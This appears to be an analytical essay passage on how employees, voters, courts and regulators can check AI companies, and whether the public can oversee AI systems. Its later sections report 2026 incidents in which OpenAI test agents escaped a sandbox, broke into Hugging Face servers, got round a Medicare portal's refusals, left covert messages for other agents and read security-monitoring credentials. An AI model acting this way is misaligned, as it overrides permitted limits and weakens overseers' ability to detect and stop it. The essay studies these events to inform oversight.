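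In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees acted against their company's commercial interests by signing a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the American military. About a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons. But in 2024 it fired about 50 employees after sit-ins against its cloud contract with the Israeli government, and in February 2025 it dropped the promise about weapons. Employees can therefore win a concession and lose it later, when fewer of them are willing to take risks for it.

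In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI firms signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". By October, the Los Angeles Times noted, leaders of AI companies were themselves calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. The letter may have influenced them, but the employees and executives may also have been responding to the same incidents involving AI agents, which came to light that summer. The executives may also have wanted rules that bound their competitors. The signatures would be stronger evidence of leverage if the employees had said what work they would refuse to do, and by when.

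Automation could weaken this leverage. Suppose a company needs all 1,000 of its researchers, who have similar skills. If 300 refuse to work on a project, the company loses 30 per cent of its capacity. If AI could do the work of 800 researchers, the company would need only 200 people, so more than 800 would have to refuse before it ran short.

Employees' leverage might grow before it shrinks. While AI still needs close supervision, one researcher might direct systems that do the work of five people, and all that work could stop if she left. The company would then have a strong reason to make her replaceable. Employees who want lasting safeguards, such as legal protection for whistleblowers, would do better to ask for them while the company still needs most of its staff.

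### Who pushed for laws and pauses

Majority support was not enough to make California's SB 1047 law. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and more than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies publicly supported it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did several prominent Democrats in Congress, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

A year later, he signed a milder law, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Advocacy groups campaigned for it, an expert panel appointed by Newsom had recommended similar measures, and Anthropic endorsed it. Public support probably made the law safer for him to sign, but he had public support in 2024 too. The differences were the content of the bill and the strength of industry opposition.

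New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, similarly signed the RAISE Act, which Bores co-wrote, in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. Illinois has since adopted an audit law, SB 315, and California enacted further AI laws in September 2026. Opinion polls alone cannot show whether the public was responsible for these laws. Comparing drafts would be more informative, since it could show whether the clauses that survived were the ones voters wanted or the ones companies could accept.

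The Texas pause on grid approvals is easier to link to pressure from voters, because the state's governor was growing more sceptical of data centres during a difficult campaign. But officials may also pause approvals, with or without an election, because they doubt that the grid can cope.

The 2026 White House accord with AI companies is weaker evidence of public influence because it is voluntary and lets the companies decide how much to change. A company that signs can leave without breaking the law, and it has little reason to accept terms it finds burdensome. President Trump has resisted slowing AI down because he fears that China would gain an advantage, but 67 per cent of adults disapproved of his handling of AI, and the accord may have been partly a response to public concern.

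Public pressure has sometimes been effective because officials had the legal authority to act on it. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2024 it announced a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control over its business. Charities, former employees and others objected. In May 2025, after discussions with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the company said the nonprofit would keep control. The attorneys general, who are elected, could have gone to court to block the original plan. The objectors lacked that power, but they could give the attorneys general reasons to use it.

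A lawsuit can also give a few people influence that a large petition lacks. In August 2025, the parents of a sixteen-year-old boy who died by suicide sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. Within a week, OpenAI announced plans for parental controls. It said it had already been working on such measures, so the lawsuit may have affected the timing more than the decision.

OpenAI made its biggest changes of course in 2026, when it paused training more than once after incidents involving its own AI agents and shelved a planned release after internal tests. No demonstration or vote was the immediate cause. Public concern may still have made it riskier to carry on, since a company that ignored a known danger could face new laws, lawsuits and resignations. One way to test this would be to compare incidents that became public with similar ones that a company could have kept secret. Outside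 pressure probably mattered if the company paused only after the public ones, but its own caution would be a better explanation if it paused after both.

### Letting the public help write the rules

A few companies have invited members of the public to help decide how their AI should behave. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, recruited about 1,000 Americans who roughly matched the adult population in age, sex, income and region. The participants used a website to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions, contributing 1,127 statements and casting more than 38,000 votes.

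Anthropic turned the statements with broad support into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. About half of its ideas overlapped with those in Anthropic's own constitution, but the public put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for disabled people. The researchers trained one model on each list. The model trained on the public's list showed less social bias in tests than the other and did about as well at language and mathematics.

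This was an experiment, and Anthropic did not promise to follow the results in its products. It later added a principle about respecting disability rights to the constitution for its Claude 3 models, and credited the experiment as the source. The public therefore had a small but traceable influence on a commercial product. Anthropic still chose the participants, decided how to combine their statements, and could remove the principle at any time.

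OpenAI tried something similar in 2025. It asked more than 1,000 people in various countries to judge how its models should respond, and compared their answers with its published rules. It changed some rules where people disagreed with them, and rejected or postponed other changes. Both companies asked how chatbots should behave, but neither let participants decide whether to build a more powerful model or who should control it.

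Governments have held citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen people study a subject and make recommendations. In 2024, Belgium's government brought together 60 people for three weekends to discuss the European Union's policy on AI. Random selection brings in people who would never join a campaign, and several days of discussion let them consider trade-offs that an opinion poll leaves out. But neither Belgium nor the EU had to follow the assembly's recommendations.

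The Kansas voters who restricted data centres had more power than any of these participants, because officials cannot repeal their rule without asking them again. An assembly on AI could have similar power if a law required a company to get its approval before a specified step, such as giving one person sole control of a powerful system. Even then, the public would have to know and care about the rule. If Anthropic dropped the principle about disability rights, most people who might object would not know it had existed.

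## Whether the public can oversee AI systems themselves

Public pressure on an AI company works through people who have customers, voters or judges to worry about. Those customers, voters and judges have no direct control over an AI system that acts against its operators' wishes. The evidence on takeovers suggests that a population can check a usurper under five conditions: people can see the violation, they agree that it is one, they have something to withhold, they have time, and they can reach those who carry out orders. All five held in Seoul in December 2024, though time nearly ran out. Two incidents in the summer of 2026 give a first indication of how far the same conditions hold for AI. In both, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step) broke into other organisations' computers.

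### Seeing it in time

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol could find and exploit security weaknesses. The test environment was supposed to keep the models off the internet. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says they got out on 8 July and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, looking for material that would help them complete the test. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

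Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered a security incident. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's own data was safe. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents, and on 20 July it connected them to the attack. Simon Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials the agents had obtained, it learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

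OpenAI's staff had seen parts of the problem much earlier. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test. On 5 July OpenAI took a compromised service offline. The leaders responsible for incidents still did not know how much the agents were communicating, and the tests resumed two days later. People outside the company had very little chance of spotting the pattern, since people with access to its records could miss it for six weeks.

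The second incident took even longer to come to light. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), an agent researching medical spending had requests refused by a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The agent got round the refusals and opened non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review covering billions of agent runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the responsible agency, keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the email the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

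| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents broke in | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| Victim knew of a breach | By 16 July | 11 September |
| OpenAI knew its agents were involved | 20 July | By 12 August |
| Public knew OpenAI's agents were involved | 21 July | 24 September |

Coup plotters have to announce themselves at some point, because nobody can obey a government they have not heard of, but an AI agent can complete a task without anyone outside knowing that it exists. The public learned of OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face attack eight days after it ended, and of the Medicare breach after about fourteen weeks. Both delays were longer than the seven days after which Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful.

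Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, was angry about OpenAI's delay and wanted investigators to find out why the government's own systems had missed the breach. Hugging Face, by contrast, discovered the intrusion it suffered without OpenAI's help. Victims can therefore help detect attacks, but only if they have good security staff, and an attack that harms nobody in particular may have no victim to report it. Both of these incidents were eventually discovered, but any that nobody discovered are missing from the record, like the self-coups that generals quietly stop.

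### Agreeing that it was a violation

OpenAI called the agents' actions an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the test. In another statement, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it said the actions were misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks. Both descriptions can be true, because an agent that steals the answers pursues a good score but defeats the purpose of the test. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

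Australian ministers also described the Medicare breach differently. Albanese called it "obviously unacceptable", while his deputy, Richard Marles, reassured the public that its impact was "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. A citizen could accept both statements and still not know whether the breach called for a protest, a fine or no response. Like Weingast's townspeople, most Australians had lost nothing and had little reason to act.

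People may never agree on what an AI system wanted, but the public does not need to settle that question to judge what the system did. Marles compared the agent to someone who had scaled a fence after being told to stay out. People can agree that the agent went where it had been told not to go without agreeing on whether it had anything like a motive. A harmless motive would offer little reassurance, because the same behaviour could recur without any malice. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI found its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round obstacles by unintended methods.

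Establishing who was responsible for a violation can be harder than establishing that it happened. A company could blame its AI for something its managers had wanted, and a ruler who uses AI could do the same. The public would then be resisting the wrong opponent. Records of the instructions people gave the system could show who was responsible, but the company usually holds those too.

### What numbers add to judgement

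A large public has one possible advantage over a small team of experts, which the French mathematician Condorcet described in 1785. His jury theorem applies when a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If each person is more likely than not to be right, and they make their mistakes independently, the majority is more likely to be right than any single member, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows.

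Take three people who are each right 60 per cent of the time. All three are right 21.6 per cent of the time and exactly two are right 43.2 per cent of the time, so the majority is right 64.8 per cent of the time. For an odd number of people n, each right with probability p, the majority's chance of being right is the sum of

C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

over every k larger than n/2, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. With 1,001 people who are each right 52 per cent of the time, the sum is about 90 per cent. Individually they do barely better than a coin, but together they make a fairly good judge.

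The same arithmetic makes a slightly misinformed public likely to be wrong. If each of the 1,001 is right only 48 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 10 per cent of the time, and a larger crowd would do worse. A campaign of AI-written messages would lower individual accuracy from 52 to 48 per cent if it misled only one in thirteen of the people who would have judged correctly. Few of them would notice any change in the quality of public debate.

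Shared errors make a crowd less reliable even when its members' average accuracy stays the same. Suppose a convincing false report circulates in a quarter of all cases, and each person is right only 37 per cent of the time in those cases and 57 per cent of the time in the rest, which keeps the average at 52. A crowd of 1,001 will be almost always wrong when the report circulates and almost always right when it does not, so it will be right in about 75 per cent of cases. Adding a million more people would not help, because they would all have read the same report.

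AI could make errors of this kind more common if many people ask the same few chatbots. If a million people repeat one assistant's answer, their agreement is closer to one person's judgement than to a million independent ones. The problem is worse when people ask whether that assistant, or the company behind it, has done something wrong. Sources that do not depend on one another, such as rival laboratories, foreign governments and newspapers with their own experts, would restore some of the independence that the theorem requires.

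However, adding more people does not make up for missing evidence. Between June and September, 27 million Australians could judge the Medicare breach no better than one could, because none of them knew about it. The theorem also assumes that somebody has already put the right question to the vote, and during those months nobody outside OpenAI was in a position to ask it.

### Overseers who defer to machines

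People whose job is to watch an automated system tend to trust it too much, a habit that psychologists call automation bias. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) tested it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* by asking students to monitor gauges in a simple flight simulator. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. Although the gauges showed both groups the same information, students with the aid noticed 59 per cent of the events it failed to point out, while students without one noticed 97 per cent.

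Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by AI. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists read breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists classified 82 per cent of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 46 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80 per cent to 20 per cent. But people do not always defer to algorithms. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) found in *Algorithm Aversion* that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even one who did worse.

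*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on an online forum, points out that people trust accurate automation more, which makes them less likely to notice when it fails. It concludes that more capable systems will be harder to supervise. Whether this matters depends on the kind of failure. Suppose a system makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 decisions and an alert overseer catches 80 of them, leaving 20. A better system makes only 10 mistakes, and its complacent overseer catches 3, leaving 7. This is an improvement for everyday errors, but if the system does something dangerous only once, the chance that the overseer misses it has risen from 20 per cent to 70.

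Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include some of those that employers, lenders, schools and hospitals use to make decisions about people. Providers must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, monitor it, override its output and stop it. Under the text that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, their tendency to rely too much on the machine.

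Awareness is a weak remedy for automation bias, since a radiologist can know all about it and still follow a bad suggestion. The position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes ways to check whether a company complies, from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure how well the oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists, but to learn whether anyone would press it, an inspector could plant errors in the system's output and count how many the overseers catch.

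When a system identifies someone from their face or other physical traits, *Article 14* requires two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. If each person wrongly accepts one false match in ten, and they err independently, both will accept only one in a hundred. But if both accept matches because they trust the machine, the second check adds almost nothing. Shared errors weaken the jury theorem in the same way. Lawmakers can also waive the requirement for policing, migration and border control where they consider it disproportionate, so protesters whom a camera has misidentified may not get this protection.

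None of these duties applies yet. Most were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. It came into force on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*), six days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Even then, Article 14 would probably not cover agents like the ones in the two incidents, because OpenAI was still training or testing them and the Act largely exempts research and testing before a system is released.

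### What people could refuse

An AI system needs electricity, chips and cooling, and for now people supply all three. OpenAI's response in July is the best evidence that refusal can work. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family by 23 July, and two days later it stopped all training and use of the model itself. It could do this without persuading the model, whereas a usurper's opponents have to win over thousands of people to achieve the same effect.

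The shutdown was also about as easy as one could be, because the model was a prototype with no customers. Even so, on 29 July OpenAI found and shut down another version from the same family. Operators can switch off only the copies they know about, and to do it they need tools that the system has not tampered with. During the incident, the agents also broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure, where, Axios reports, they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring.

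The pessimistic view is that people will still be able to turn AI systems off but will depend on them too much to do so. It builds on the argument by Kulveit and colleagues that institutions serve people largely because they need people. That need is still great. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour. But companies that insist on close human oversight may lose out to rivals that delegate more to AI. Workers will also stop learning skills that they expect machines to take over, so each year fewer people will be able to do the work without the machines.

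The more people depend on an AI system, the surer they need to be that it is dangerous before they switch it off. Let p be the chance that the system will do serious harm if it stays on, H the size of that harm and C the harm from switching it off. Roughly, sensible people will switch it off when p × H is greater than C. If H is 100 and C is 2, any chance above 2 per cent is enough. Once hospitals, banks and power grids rely on the system and C has risen to 40, the chance must be above 40 per cent. Even after three months, the Medicare breach had not made people anywhere near that sure of future harm.

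A shutdown would also harm some people more than others. A town whose hospital depended on the system would resist a shutdown, while a town without such a hospital might welcome it. A country that switched off alone would fear falling behind its rivals. Customers have already fought to keep a model running, when OpenAI removed GPT-4o.

Neither view has been tested on a large scale, and both could be right at different times. They differ mainly on whether people will act while C is still low. C need not rise as fast as AI spreads. A hospital that trains its staff to work without its AI system, and has them practise for a day each year, can justify switching it off on weaker evidence than one whose staff have forgotten how to work without it. This practice costs money and brings no benefit in an ordinary year, so competition would tend to eliminate it unless a law required it.

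Anyone who wants to stop an AI system also has to reach the people who run it. A crowd can appeal to soldiers directly, and in Grewal's survey, reminding conscripts that the army and the people are brothers made them more inclined towards restraint. An AI agent has no such tie to the crowd. Its developers can train it to refuse certain orders, but they have to do this beforehand, and nobody can count on changing its behaviour by appealing to it during an incident.

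The engineers on call are easier to reach, but their position differs from that of a soldier in front of a parliament, who can see what he is being asked to do. As far as OpenAI's report shows, the staff who let the test continue on 27 June misjudged what they were looking at and did not face a choice between obedience and conscience. A demonstration outside the building would not have corrected their mistake, but a rule telling them to stop a test whenever agents began communicating in an unexpected way might have.

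The agents could also leave messages where other agents would find them, without the risk from informers that citizens under a usurper usually face. OpenAI says that some of these messages drew other agents away from their assigned goals. Citizens have to work out whether their neighbours are ready to act before they risk anything themselves, but software that shares information this easily may not have that problem.

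### Guarding the people who watch

In Seoul, the crowd helped mainly by giving lawmakers time to vote. The public could play a similar part in overseeing AI. Specialists such as security teams, outside auditors, regulators and employees who report dangers would watch the systems, and the public would defend those specialists against companies and governments that want to limit what they can see.

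Under this arrangement, the public would judge whether a company reported a break-in by a legal deadline, which most people can do by comparing two dates. Few people have the technical knowledge to judge whether the alert of 27 June justified stopping a test. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had recorded the incident at least 29 days before it emailed Services Australia. If the law had set a three-day deadline, people could have seen that the company missed it without understanding how the agent got in. Individual citizens should answer questions like that correctly far more than 52 per cent of the time. A published list of such duties would also settle in advance what counts as a violation, which is what Weingast wanted from a constitution.

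In October, OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament that they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that reporting was currently voluntary. On 10 November, less than seven weeks after the public learned of the Medicare breach, Albanese promised mandatory reporting and a regulator that could test AI models and impose large penalties, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027, so companies still have time to weaken it.

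A government can also be an unreliable guardian. Later in November, a senator's request led a minister to release almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. Information Age found messages in which officials worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready. The officials may just have wanted time to check the facts, but the public knows about both sides' delays in such detail only because a senator asked for the messages and journalists read them, which required no technical knowledge of AI.

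After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI commissioned an analysis from two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the messages in May, the decision of 27 June and the break-in to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. OpenAI disclosed all of these in its own report, but it decided which events outsiders would check. Investigators with legal powers can set their own limits. Alabama's attorney general, for example, subpoenaed the company in August.

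Specialists have weaknesses too. They can't read billions of agent runs, so they will use AI to search them and may defer to what it reports. They often depend on AI companies for access, and sometimes for their next job. If the public trusts a single institute and it makes a mistake, everyone will again be judging from one false report. Several bodies with separate funding and their own access to the records would be safer, though they would cost more and sometimes contradict one another in public.

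Better watchdogs would not give the public more time to react. A regulator that is told of a break-in within three days may hear too late to stop one that lasts two. Someone inside the company therefore has to be able to halt a system first and justify it afterwards, and that person faces a choice much like a soldier's. Most people will let a test run if they would be reprimanded for stopping it by mistake but would usually face no consequences for letting it continue. The public can help to change those incentives by supporting laws that protect engineers who stop a system in good faith. It has to win such laws while companies and governments still need its work, money and votes. Kulveit and colleagues expect the public to lose that leverage, which would also leave the watchdogs with no one to defend them.
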